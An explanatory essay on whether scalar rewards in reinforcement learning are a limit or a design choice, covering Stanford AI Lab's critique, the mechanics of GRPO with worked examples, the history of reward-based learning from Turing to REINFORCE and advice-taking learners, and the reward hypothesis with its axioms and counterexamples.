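# Scalar rewards in reinforcement learning: a limit on learning from experience, or a design choice?

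## The claim and what it is about

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns from the results of its own attempts. The system tries something, an evaluator judges the outcome, and a training algorithm changes the system to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The algorithm usually receives the judgement as a single number, the reward. Researchers trained game-playing programs this way in the 2010s, and developers now use it to make large language models better at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a computer can check the result.

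Stanford AI Lab's blog post *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* objects directly to scalar rewards, which reduce feedback to a single number. Someone who reviews a piece of work usually knows what went wrong and how to fix it. According to the lab, reinforcement learning compresses that knowledge into a reward, then looks for correlations between rewards and actions over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The lab says this is because the algorithms "were designed for scalar supervision", not because learning from experience requires it.

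The post illustrates this with a cake. A judge likes the shavings on top, finds the ganache perfectly tempered and wants far more cherries throughout, but writes down only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake did better than one that scored 3, but not that it needs more cherries or that the ganache should stay as it is. The baker will probably have to bake many more cakes to find that out.

In this story, information is lost when the judge writes the score, before any learning starts. The same thing can happen in programming tasks, when running a program against tests produces an error message and a list of failed cases but the training code keeps only a 0. The objection applies only if the evaluator has more information than the score conveys, as a medical or culinary expert does. An automatic checker for a mathematics problem only compares the final answer with the correct one, so it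 produces little information beyond the score, and richer feedback would have to come from another source.

Stanford AI Lab qualifies its claim in two ways, both in footnotes. The claim is mainly about policy gradients, the dominant family of algorithms for training language models after their initial training on text. The lab also holds that giving a numerical reward at every step, instead of one at the end, would not remove the problem. Per-step rewards help locate when an attempt went wrong, but they still leave out what the mistake was and how to correct it.

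The lab's practical argument is that a written comment adds little to the time and effort each attempt already takes. A research agent, meaning a language model that searches, runs tools and writes up what it finds, may work for 5 to 30 minutes on one task and leave a long log of tool calls and errors. The lab also argues that the evaluator has already done the thinking behind the comment. This is plausible for a human expert who has read the log, but less so for an evaluator who has only glanced at the result and would need to do extra work to diagnose it.

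### From an attempt to an update

Judging the claim requires some vocabulary, and a look at where the number enters the calculation.

A policy is the rule by which a learner chooses what to do. In a language model, the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), given the question and the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe it as a series of decisions, one per token, that ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches its length limit. A scalar reward is a single number for how good an outcome or a step was. In that paper's experiments, an answer earns 1 if it contains the correct final result and 0 otherwise.

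Rich feedback contains more than a judgment of quality. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programming environment that reports a division-by-zero error, the line where it occurred, and the input that caused it. The scalar reward for this program would be 0, the same as for a program that ran without errors but printed the wrong answer.

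A policy-gradient algorithm makes sampled actions more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. Its basic update, for a question q and a rollout o, is

∇J = E[ R(q, o) · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

J is the average reward, which training tries to raise. R(q, o) is the reward for the rollout, and π(o | q) is the probability that the policy gives to that rollout. ∇ is the direction to move the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) to increase whatever follows the symbol. E means an average over many questions and rollouts. Training therefore takes the change of weights that would make each rollout more likely, multiplies it by that rollout's reward, and averages the results.

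The log-probability of a whole rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so an outcome reward (a single number given at the end) multiplies the term for every token. The reward determines how far the weights move for that rollout and, if it can be negative, whether the update makes the rollout more or less likely. The rest of the update's direction depends on the tokens the model sampled.

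In practice the algorithm subtracts a baseline b from the reward, which gives

∇J = E[ (R(q, o) − b) · ∇ log π(o | q) ]

The difference R − b is the advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than the baseline b. Liu and colleagues prove that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if it does not depend on the action being assessed. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the baseline's contribution to the update averages out to zero. The baseline does change how noisy the updates are. Without one, if rewards are only 0 or 1, a failed rollout adds nothing to the update, and the algorithm learns only by reinforcing successes.

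Credit assignment means working out which parts of a rollout caused its result, and this update barely does it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained the problem in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and training then makes every token more likely, including those in the wrong approaches. He called this "sucking supervision through a straw", a phrase the Stanford post borrows. He also thought that the methods used before reinforcement learning, which imitated people, were much worse.

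Scoring each step, which seems the obvious fix, is difficult. Karpathy explained to Patel that a computer can check a final answer by comparing it with the correct one, but there is no equally simple check for a partial solution.

### Eight attempts at one problem

The algorithm behind much of this debate is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts on the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. In its simplest form, the advantage of rollout i is

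Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

where rᵢ is the reward of that rollout. The original version also divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Liu and colleagues drop the division because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, and Hübotter and colleagues likewise use the undivided form.

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failed one has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. If a successful attempt runs to 600 tokens and spends 200 of them on an approach it later abandons, all 600 receive +0.75. If an attempt fails because of a slip in the last line, all its tokens receive −0.25, the same as in an attempt that misread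 the question.

This is cruder than what a teacher would do, but it is not hopeless. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the whole update is a multiple of one difference: the average direction that would make the correct attempts more likely, minus the average direction that would make the incorrect ones more likely. In the form that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the multiplier is k(G − k)/G² for k correct attempts out of G. With two successes in eight attempts it is 12/64, about 0.19, and it peaks at 0.25 when four of the eight succeed.

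Habits that appear equally often in good and bad attempts therefore tend to cancel out, while those that appear more often in good attempts tend to survive. The algorithm does assign credit, but statistically, so it needs many attempts to distinguish useful steps from accidental ones. A learner's sample efficiency is usually measured by how few attempts it needs to reach a given level of performance.

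Now suppose all eight attempts fail. The average is 0, so every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed, since 1 − 1 is also 0. Liu and colleagues conclude that if a model never produces a correct answer to begin with, this kind of reinforcement learning has no signal with which to improve it.

Groups like these are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G attempts succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G, assuming independent attempts. For a problem that it solves one time in twenty, this happens in about 66% of groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems for which other researchers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 64 tries.

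| Attempts per problem | Share of problems expected to give no update |
|---|---|
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 44% |
| 16 | 32% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, which agrees well with the formula. Larger groups help, except on the 4.0% of problems that Llama never solved and the 7.2% it always solved, where no group size produces a contrast. The percentages describe one fixed model on one collection, so they indicate the scale of the effect but do not measure the waste in an actual training run, where the model's success rates keep changing. A group without contrast is also not always a loss, because a model that gets a problem right every time has little left to learn from it.

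The Stanford objection is strongest on hard problems. Eight failed programs might contain eight different bugs, and one program might be a single character away from a correct solution, but all eight receive the same reward. GRPO then makes no update, which is partly a result of its choice of baseline. Bay and Yearick point to a variant that scores each attempt against a fixed constant, so it produces an update even when all attempts receive the same reward. After eight failures, this update can make those attempts less likely, but it doesn't indicate what to try instead.

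### Three questions in one claim

The claim that scalar reward is a design choice can concern at least three questions: whether a goal must be expressible as one number, whether one number must drive the update, and whether using one number is what makes learning slow. Discussions often conflate these questions, though their answers can differ.

A goal can be scalar even when the best instruction for pursuing it is a sentence. The judge may well be able to rate every possible cake from 0 to 5 in complete agreement with her own taste. A single number for each cake then represents her preferences, but her remark about the cherries is still useful to the baker because it concerns how to make a better cake. Conversely, if she cares about taste and cost and cannot decide how much of one to give up for the other, a longer critique will not settle which of two cakes she prefers.

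Whether the update itself needs a number depends on the learning method. In the policy-gradient formula, R multiplies a direction of change, so a sentence about cherries cannot take its place. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) accept in *Feedback Descent*, the paper behind the Stanford post, that free-form comments do not define a quantity that calculus can optimise and so cannot directly drive changes to a model's weights. Their method leaves the weights unchanged and has a language model rewrite a piece of text in response to written criticism, with a better-or-worse verdict determining which version to keep.

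Hübotter and colleagues do change the weights. They show the model feedback on its own attempt and train it towards the predictions it makes after seeing that feedback. The update still consists of numbers, as any change to a model's weights must, but these numbers differ from token to token, and the algorithm computes them from text. Their design drops the single number per attempt, though they still judge the finished model by its accuracy, which is a scalar. So one can consistently answer yes about the goal and no about the update.

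Whether scalar rewards make learning slow is an empirical question, and the hardest of the three to settle. Hübotter and colleagues attribute the key limitation to scalar outcome rewards, not to reinforcement learning as such. An outcome reward is a single number and arrives only at the end, and either property could slow learning. Scoring each step would remove the delay, but the reward would still be scalar. Stanford AI Lab concedes that value-based methods, which estimate how much future reward to expect from each situation, need fewer samples than policy gradients because they spread credit over time. These methods use the same scalar rewards, so at least some of the slowness comes from how policy gradients use those rewards.

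An experiment by Hübotter and colleagues provides further evidence. They compared their method with GRPO in an environment that returned only a score, with no critique or error message. Their method used the model's successful attempts as feedback on its failed ones, and on average it reached higher accuracy than GRPO. The extra information was already in the rollouts, but GRPO made less use of it.

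## How reinforcement learning came to use a single number

Stanford AI Lab writes that the algorithms "were designed for scalar supervision", implying that researchers could have built learners that accepted more than a number but did not. The historical record partly supports this. People saw the limits of teaching by reward before most of the algorithms existed, and several tried to get around them. But those who settled on a single number usually had reasons, some of which still hold.

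### Turing's objection

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it, which he thought might be quicker than programming an adult mind. One way to educate it was to use rewards and punishments. The machine would be built so that events shortly before a punishment signal became unlikely to happen again, while events that led up to a reward became more likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things this way, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

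Turing then pointed out that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. His example was a child learning "Casabianca", a poem by Felicia Hemans that British schoolchildren used to memorize. If the child could discover the text only by making guesses that the teacher answered yes or no, as in Twenty Questions, and every "no" were a blow, the child would be very sore by the end.

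The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. Finding one letter among 26 equally likely ones takes about 4.7 yes-or-no questions, because the best question halves the remaining possibilities and 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26. The whole line therefore takes roughly 127 questions, and around half the answers are blows. A child who knows English could guess many of the letters and would need far fewer questions, but a teacher can read the line aloud in a few seconds.

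Turing concluded that rewards and punishments could be at best part of the teaching process, and that the teacher also needed "unemotional" channels, which communicate without rewarding or punishing. He suggested using rewards and punishments to teach the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one, and then sending the orders through the unemotional channels. This would greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments required. He also sketched how a machine with built-in logic might follow an order. The teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with a stored statement that everything the teacher says is true, and starts the homework.

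Another remark in the same paper comes even closer to the Stanford argument for written criticism over a bare score, though Turing made it decades before any program could read criticism. He compared the development of a child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because the experimenter does not have to rely on random mutations. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

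### Cats, matchboxes and optimal control

The idea of learning from a single quantity came from the study of animals. In 1911 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who had watched cats learn to escape from puzzle boxes, stated the law of effect. According to this law, when satisfaction closely follows a response, the animal connects that response more firmly with the situation and becomes more likely to repeat it. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort produces a larger change. The animal therefore learns from the situation, its own response and a feeling that varies along one dimension. Thorndike had little reason to consider richer feedback, because cats cannot understand an explanation of how to open a box.

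The first learning machines copied this arrangement. In his 1954 doctoral dissertation, Marvin Minsky described an analog machine he had built from components called SNARCs, short for Stochastic Neural-Analog Reinforcement Calculators. Each component passed a signal on with an adjustable probability, and a reward changed that probability in the components that had just been active. One signal was enough because each component kept a trace of its own recent activity, which determined whether the reward changed it. The same year, Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark used a digital computer to simulate a neural network that learned by trial and error from signals of success and failure. They soon moved on to pattern recognition, where the trainer supplies the correct answer for every example.

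Donald Michie's MENACE, from the early 1960s, played noughts and crosses using matchboxes, one for each position in the game. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the possible moves, and an operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used during play, or removed some, depending on the result. A win therefore strengthened every move MENACE had made, including the poor ones, much as GRPO gives every token of a successful rollout the same advantage.

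Engineers who worked on optimal control arrived at a single number by a different route. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams divide control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the controller has to follow a reference trajectory, as when a furnace must keep to a temperature schedule. In optimal control, it has to maximise or minimise some measure of the system's behaviour, and there may be no reference trajectory. For example, an engineer who wants to minimise an aircraft's fuel use can add up the fuel used on any flight without knowing what the best flight looks like.

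In the 1950s Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method for solving such problems one decision at a time. In its simplest form, where each action has a certain outcome, it rests on the equation

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of situation s, the largest total reward obtainable from there on. r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a, s′ is the situation that follows, and maxₐ means the highest total over the available actions. Suppose one road from a junction gives a reward of 2 and leads to a place worth 5, while another gives 4 and leads to a place worth 1. The totals are 7 and 5, so the first road is better and the junction is worth 7. When outcomes are uncertain, the method averages over them.

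The calculation adds rewards, averages them and compares the results, which can't be done with sentences. Using numbers also loses no information here, because Bellman's method assumes a complete description of the problem, including a reward that the engineer has set in advance for every action. No judge watches the attempts, so there are no comments to discard. The cake judge knows more about a particular cake than her "4/5" conveys, but the fuel bill is all the engineer wants to reduce.

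### Learning with a critic

In *Punish/Reward*, Widrow, Gupta and Maitra (1973) brought learning from success and failure back to adaptive networks when most researchers were training them on correct answers. They called it learning with a critic, as opposed to learning with a teacher. Their learner was an adaptive threshold element, a unit that multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and gives one of two outputs depending on whether the sum passes a threshold. It played blackjack, repeatedly deciding whether to take another card.

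The feedback was whether the element won or lost the game. After a win, the training procedure treated every decision the element had made as correct and adjusted the weights towards it. After a loss, it treated the opposite decisions as correct. The element began with no knowledge of the game or its objective, and came to perform nearly as well as the optimal strategy that the mathematician Edward Thorp had worked out.

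A single signal was enough in blackjack partly because each decision had only two options. If taking a card was wrong, standing was right, so criticism of a decision also showed what the player should have done. The criticism was often mistaken, since a player can decide well and still lose, but good decisions win more often than bad ones, so the errors tend to average out over many games. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Learning that one was wrong rules out only that one, so the success at blackjack is poor evidence that the same signal would be an efficient way to teach a model to write.

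Modern reinforcement learning grew out of dissatisfaction with learning from labelled examples, and its early researchers deliberately chose reward as an alternative. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who received the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, described how the field began in a Communications of the ACM interview, *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. In the late 1970s they worked at the University of Massachusetts on a project that Harry Klopf had persuaded the US Air Force to fund. The project explored Klopf's hypothesis that individual neurons behave like hedonists, seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Sutton recalled that Klopf thought machine learning had lost the idea of an agent that learns and had become pattern recognition.

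In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson described a learning program that balanced a pole hinged to a moving cart. Its inputs were the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. At each step it pushed the cart left or right. The only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole fell too far or the cart reached the end of its track. In a long run, the program might make thousands of pushes before receiving that signal.

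The learner dealt with the delay by having two parts. One part chose the pushes, and the other, called the critic, learned to predict how soon failure would come. The change in prediction from one moment to the next then served as an immediate reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the signal from outside, V is the critic's prediction before and after the push, and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that gives less weight to later events. If a push moves the cart from a situation with a value of −0.2 to one with a value of −0.6, and nothing has failed yet, then with γ taken as 1 for simplicity, δ is 0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. The learner becomes less likely to make that push in that situation, well before the pole falls. A single rare number could train a controller this way because the critic used the stream of measurements from the cart to identify where things had begun to go wrong.

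Barto, Sutton and Watkins later showed how this kind of learning fits into the framework of dynamic programming, so reward from animal psychology and reward from control theory had become the same quantity. They note that tasks with delayed consequences are common but hard to treat with supervised learning, in which a trainer provides the right answer for each case. Dynamic programming can solve these tasks given an accurate model of the system. The pole-balancer had no such model and learned its values from experience.

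Ronald Williams's REINFORCE, published in 1992, is the direct ancestor of the policy gradients that developers now use on language models. It applied to networks whose units choose their outputs at random, with probabilities that depend on the weights. Its update is the policy-gradient formula with a baseline, applied to each weight. Williams proved that, on average, these updates point in a direction that increases the expected reward. The proof assumes almost nothing about the source of the reward. The algorithm requires no information about how the environment works or why an output received its score, so the environment can be a game, a machine or a person assigning scores. That generality is much of the method's appeal, but it is also why the method cannot use an explanation even when the environment provides one.

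### Evaluation and instruction

Sutton and Barto distinguish evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the chosen action was, from instructive feedback, which indicates the correct action regardless of which action the learner took. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that reinforcement learning is essentially evaluative, and that designers never tell the system what to do in a given situation.

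For example, a player who pulls the third lever in a row of ten slot machines and wins 5 coins has received an evaluation. The player can't tell from this win whether 5 is the best or the worst payout in the row, and has to try other levers to find out. If a bystander who knows the machines says "pull the seventh", the player has received an instruction and doesn't need to search. Barto also connected evaluation with search in the interview, where he described trial and error as a search for something that earns a high evaluation.

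For researchers at the time, the usual alternative to a score was a full set of correct answers, which only a teacher who knows a great deal can supply. In *A Dual Back-Propagation Scheme for Scalar Reward Learning*, Munro points out that ordinary supervised rules for neural networks require a target value for every output unit, and he considers it much more realistic to assume a single signal of how good the response was. In pole balancing, for example, someone can see that the pole has fallen without knowing what force the motor should have applied at each moment beforehand, so on this view the scalar made it possible to learn from teachers who knew less.

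The Stanford post describes a different teacher, who knows more than a score but less than a complete answer. The judge's request for more cherries doesn't fit neatly into evaluation or instruction, because it depends on the cake the baker made, as an evaluation does, but also gives a direction for changing the recipe. A division-by-zero error message reports what happened, without grading the program or showing what the programmer should have written. Evaluation and instruction are therefore better understood as two pure forms of feedback than as a complete list, and most feedback from reviewers and computers lies somewhere between them.

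### Learners that took advice

Some researchers tried to give learners more than a number. In a paper published in 1959, John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would store statements in a formal logical language and draw conclusions from them. People could then improve its behaviour by telling it facts about its situation and what they wanted from it. The proposed program did not use rewards. It followed the part of Turing's scheme in which the teacher gives orders through a separate channel, while other researchers followed the part that used reward.

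Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, combined the two. They were addressing the same problem as the Stanford post, that reinforcement learning usually needs a large number of training episodes. Their system was a Q-learner, which estimates how much future reward each available action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A neural network produced the estimates. A person watched the system act and could offer suggestions at any time by writing instructions in a simple programming language.

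Course slides from Kansas State University (2000) describe how the advice got into the network. The agent was learning to play a video game, and the observer wrote rules using a fixed set of terms for that game. A compiler translated the terms into conditions that the network could compute. One rule might be that the agent should move east if an enemy is near and to the west.

The method for building such a rule into a network came from earlier work on knowledge-based neural networks. The program adds a new unit with an input for each condition and sets its weights so that it switches on only when all the conditions hold. With two conditions, each input could have a weight of 4 and the unit a threshold of 6. The inputs then add up to 8 if both conditions hold, which switches the unit on, but only to 4 if just one does. The unit's output raises the estimated value of moving east. Because the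 rule is now made of ordinary weights, later training can adjust it like the rest of the network.

Advice changes what the learner expects, and the rewards that follow confirm that expectation or gradually weaken it, so the learner can correct for bad advice. Maclin and Shavlik report that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward, that it helped at whatever stage of training the observer gave it, and that further advice could bring further gains. Their method also did better than a naive method of using the same kind of advice. Statistical significance means that the gains were unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure their size. The results still show that reinforcement learning could use feedback other than a scalar in 1996, and learn more from experience as a result.

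To use a formal advice language, somebody had to define its vocabulary for each task, write the compiler and teach the advisers to use it. Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted people to be able to advise a simulated football player in English. They had to treat this as two research problems: translating English into a formal advice language, and using the formal advice in a reinforcement learner. Torrey, Walker and colleagues (2008), in *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, still wrote that reinforcement learners were typically unable to take advice. They called this limitation "unnatural" and said it was one reason such systems learned more slowly than people and animals do.

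### How far "design choice" fits

Two recent accounts differ on whether the designers had a choice. Stanford AI Lab implies that they did. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, write that when Sutton set out the reward hypothesis, the idea that a single number can express any goal, feedback "had to be reduced to scalar rewards" for the algorithms to operate. This is a little too strong, since the advice-taking systems put rules directly into a learner's network. But for most of the field's history, richer feedback was seldom practical. The advice-taking systems needed a new formal vocabulary for every task, and the 1983 pole-balancer had no way to use a sentence.

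Besides being easy for a machine to receive, a number puts any two outcomes in order, however different they are, and can be averaged when luck affects the result. It also lets one algorithm serve many tasks. The method that learned to balance a pole can learn a board game once someone writes a new scoring rule, whereas a rule about enemies to the west does not apply to blackjack. Large language models have removed the difficulty of reading feedback, but a number still has these other advantages, and even Feedback Descent still uses a judgment of better or worse.

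One remaining view is that evaluative feedback defines reinforcement learning. If so, a learner that receives corrections is solving a different and easier problem, and criticizing reinforcement learning for leaving corrections out makes little sense. Sutton's remarks to Communications of the ACM suggest a version of this view. He distinguishes learning from experience from learning from data that people provide, and places large language models in the second category. A pastry judge's advice would belong there too. The definition is reasonable, and it has been useful because it directed attention to exploration and delayed reward, which a supply of correct answers would have hidden.

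It does not justify discarding an error message, though. The message comes from running the program, so it is part of the learner's experience even on a strict reading. The standard framework also doesn't limit what a learner may observe. Along with the reward, the environment sends information about the current situation, such as the position and speed reported by the cart's sensors, and the designer can make that information as detailed as they like. Sutton himself objects to the idea that learning from rewards and penalties excludes reasoning or learning a model of the world. Reducing the message to a 0 is customary in policy gradient methods, but the definition of reinforcement learning does not require it.

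Using a scalar reward is therefore more of a design choice in current language-model training than it was in the 1980s. Barto and Sutton chose to study learning from evaluation, and a scalar was the sensible input for that problem and the learners they had. Developers whose model can read its own error messages can also use those messages as feedback, which Barto and Sutton could not do with their learners.

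## Whether a goal must be a single number

Researchers had used scalar rewards for decades before Richard Sutton wrote down a general justification for them. His reward hypothesis, published on a web page in 2004, holds that all of "what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of one number that the learner receives over time. Michael Littman, another reinforcement-learning researcher, presented the idea in a 2017 lecture, and it appears in the 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives its other name, the reinforcement learning hypothesis.

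The hypothesis claims that a goal comes down to one number per step, that the numbers for different steps add up, and that only the average total matters when luck affects the result. Someone could accept that a number can express a goal and still reject the rest. For instance, a cook may care whether the courses of a meal go together, and adding up a separate mark for each course would miss that.

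In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) explain the hypothesis's importance using John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If McCarthy was right and every goal is a matter of maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence.

### From preferences to a number

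The mathematical support for the hypothesis comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a single number can represent someone's preferences between gambles, where a gamble is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Their theorem requires four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Having no view is not an option.
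- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, so preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: if the person prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third gamble at the same odds does not change that. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
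- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These conditions are enough to construct the number. Suppose the judge in Stanford AI Lab's example prefers a cherry cake to a lemon cake, and a lemon cake to a burnt one. We can give the cherry cake a value of 1 and the burnt cake 0, then offer her a choice between the lemon cake and a gamble between the other two, varying the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble has an 80% chance of the cherry cake, the lemon cake is worth 0.8. A coin toss between the other two is worth 0.5, so she prefers the lemon cake.

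Each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that average utility ranks every gamble as she does, if and only if her preferences satisfy the four axioms. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### Rewards that add up over time

A utility for a finished cake still has to be turned into a reward for each step of baking. Bowling and colleagues treat a whole sequence of observations and actions, called a history, as the outcome, and apply the theorem to gambles between histories. They can then define the reward for a step as the change in utility it brings. If a step raises the utility of the history from 3 to 5, its reward is 2.

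However, this reward may depend on everything that has happened before, so whoever computes it must remember the entire history. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent experience. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It concerns what happens when the same step t comes before two different histories, A and B. In terms of utility, it requires that

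u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Here u is the utility, and t·A is the history that begins with t and continues as A. The factor γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. Now let B be the empty history, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the step alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

This is a sum of rewards in which γ gives later rewards less weight, much as it did for the critic in the pole-balancing program.

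Under the axiom, a first step can make what follows matter less, but it can't turn the worse continuation into the better one. Suppose a concert is worth 10 more than an evening at home, and γ is 0.9 for doing the washing-up. After the washing-up, the concert is still better by 9. The axiom fails for someone who enjoys a concert only after a quiet afternoon, unless the description of the concert includes the afternoon.

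Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward and a discount factor can represent someone's preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy all five axioms. They also give an efficient algorithm for constructing the reward. Their result settles the reward hypothesis by establishing the conditions under which it holds.

Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it, since a person can pursue a consistent goal badly. This explains mistakes, but it is less convincing when people stand by their choices after someone has explained the inconsistency.

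### Goals that break the axioms

Completeness is hard to satisfy when a goal combines values of different kinds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. The same may be true of happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a small bonus, but someone who cannot compare them may still be undecided.

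Goals that include a limit on an average can violate independence. Bowling and colleagues prove this with a small abstract environment, and a taxi firm can illustrate it. The firm wants to earn as much as possible per shift while using no more than 10 litres of fuel on average. Plan A earns 100 and uses 10 litres, plan B earns 160 and uses 12, and plan C earns 80 and uses 8. The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. If it tosses a coin before each shift and uses C half the time, mixing A with C earns an average of 90 on 9 litres, and mixing B with C earns 120 on 10. Both mixtures respect the limit, so the firm prefers the one containing B because it earns more.

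The preference has reversed, so one number per plan cannot represent it, because A would have to be worth more than B in the first choice and less than B in the second. The plans interact because the limit applies only to the average. If a firm wanted every shift to stay under 10 litres, a single number would work reasonably well, because the firm could subtract a large penalty from the reward for any shift that went over.

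Independence also rules out some attitudes to risk. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires people who prefer the guaranteed $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

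### Two shelves and two flavours

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the hypothesis by imagining that Alice knows what she wants and has to convey it to Bob, a learner who maximises reward. Her task might be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories (the sequences of situations and actions that a policy produces). They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

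Their clearest example has two states and two actions. Suppose a learner fills two bakery shelves in turn. Action 1 puts a chocolate cake on the shelf, and action 2 a lemon cake. The owner wants one of each, in either order, so (1,2) and (2,1) are acceptable, but (1,1) and (2,2) are not. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for actions 1 and 2 at the first shelf, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards at the second.

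| Actions at the two shelves | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | yes | a₁ + b₂ |
| (2,1) | yes | a₂ + b₁ |
| (1,1) | no | a₁ + b₁ |
| (2,2) | no | a₂ + b₂ |

The two acceptable pairs together earn a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unacceptable pairs. If each acceptable pair earned more than either unacceptable one, the acceptable pairs' total would be higher, which is impossible. For example, with a₁ = 3, a₂ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 2, (1,2) earns the most, 5, but (2,1) earns the least, 1, while the unacceptable pairs earn 3 each.

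Discounting doesn't help, because the learner visits the shelves in the same order whatever it does, so a discount multiplies each shelf's rewards by the same weight in every row. Abel and colleagues argue more generally that a Markov reward cannot make the right action at one shelf depend on the action the learner takes at the other. They conclude that changing the discount factor or the transitions between states would not let such a reward express the task.

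In a less interesting failure they describe, Alice cares what Bob would do in a state he never reaches. No reward can distinguish two policies that differ only in that state, but Bowling and colleagues point out that both lead to identical outcomes, so anyone who defines goals by outcomes has no reason to prefer one.

Abel and colleagues also provide algorithms that, for any finite environment Alice knows, find a suitable reward or establish that none exists. The algorithm for acceptable policies treats the rewards as unknowns and requires every acceptable policy to score higher than the unacceptable ones that differ from it by one action. It then uses a standard optimisation method to look for rewards that meet all these requirements. They tested this on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting,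 some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are unlikely to resemble the tasks people set, so this share does not indicate how often a designer would run into the problem.

### What memory repairs

The bakery task becomes easy if the state records what is on the first shelf. "At the second shelf" then splits into two states, one with chocolate on the first shelf and one with lemon. The owner gives no reward for the first shelf, then 1 at the second shelf for the missing flavour or 0 for a repeat. Both acceptable pairs now earn 1 and both unacceptable pairs earn 0. The reward is still a single number that depends only on the current state and action.

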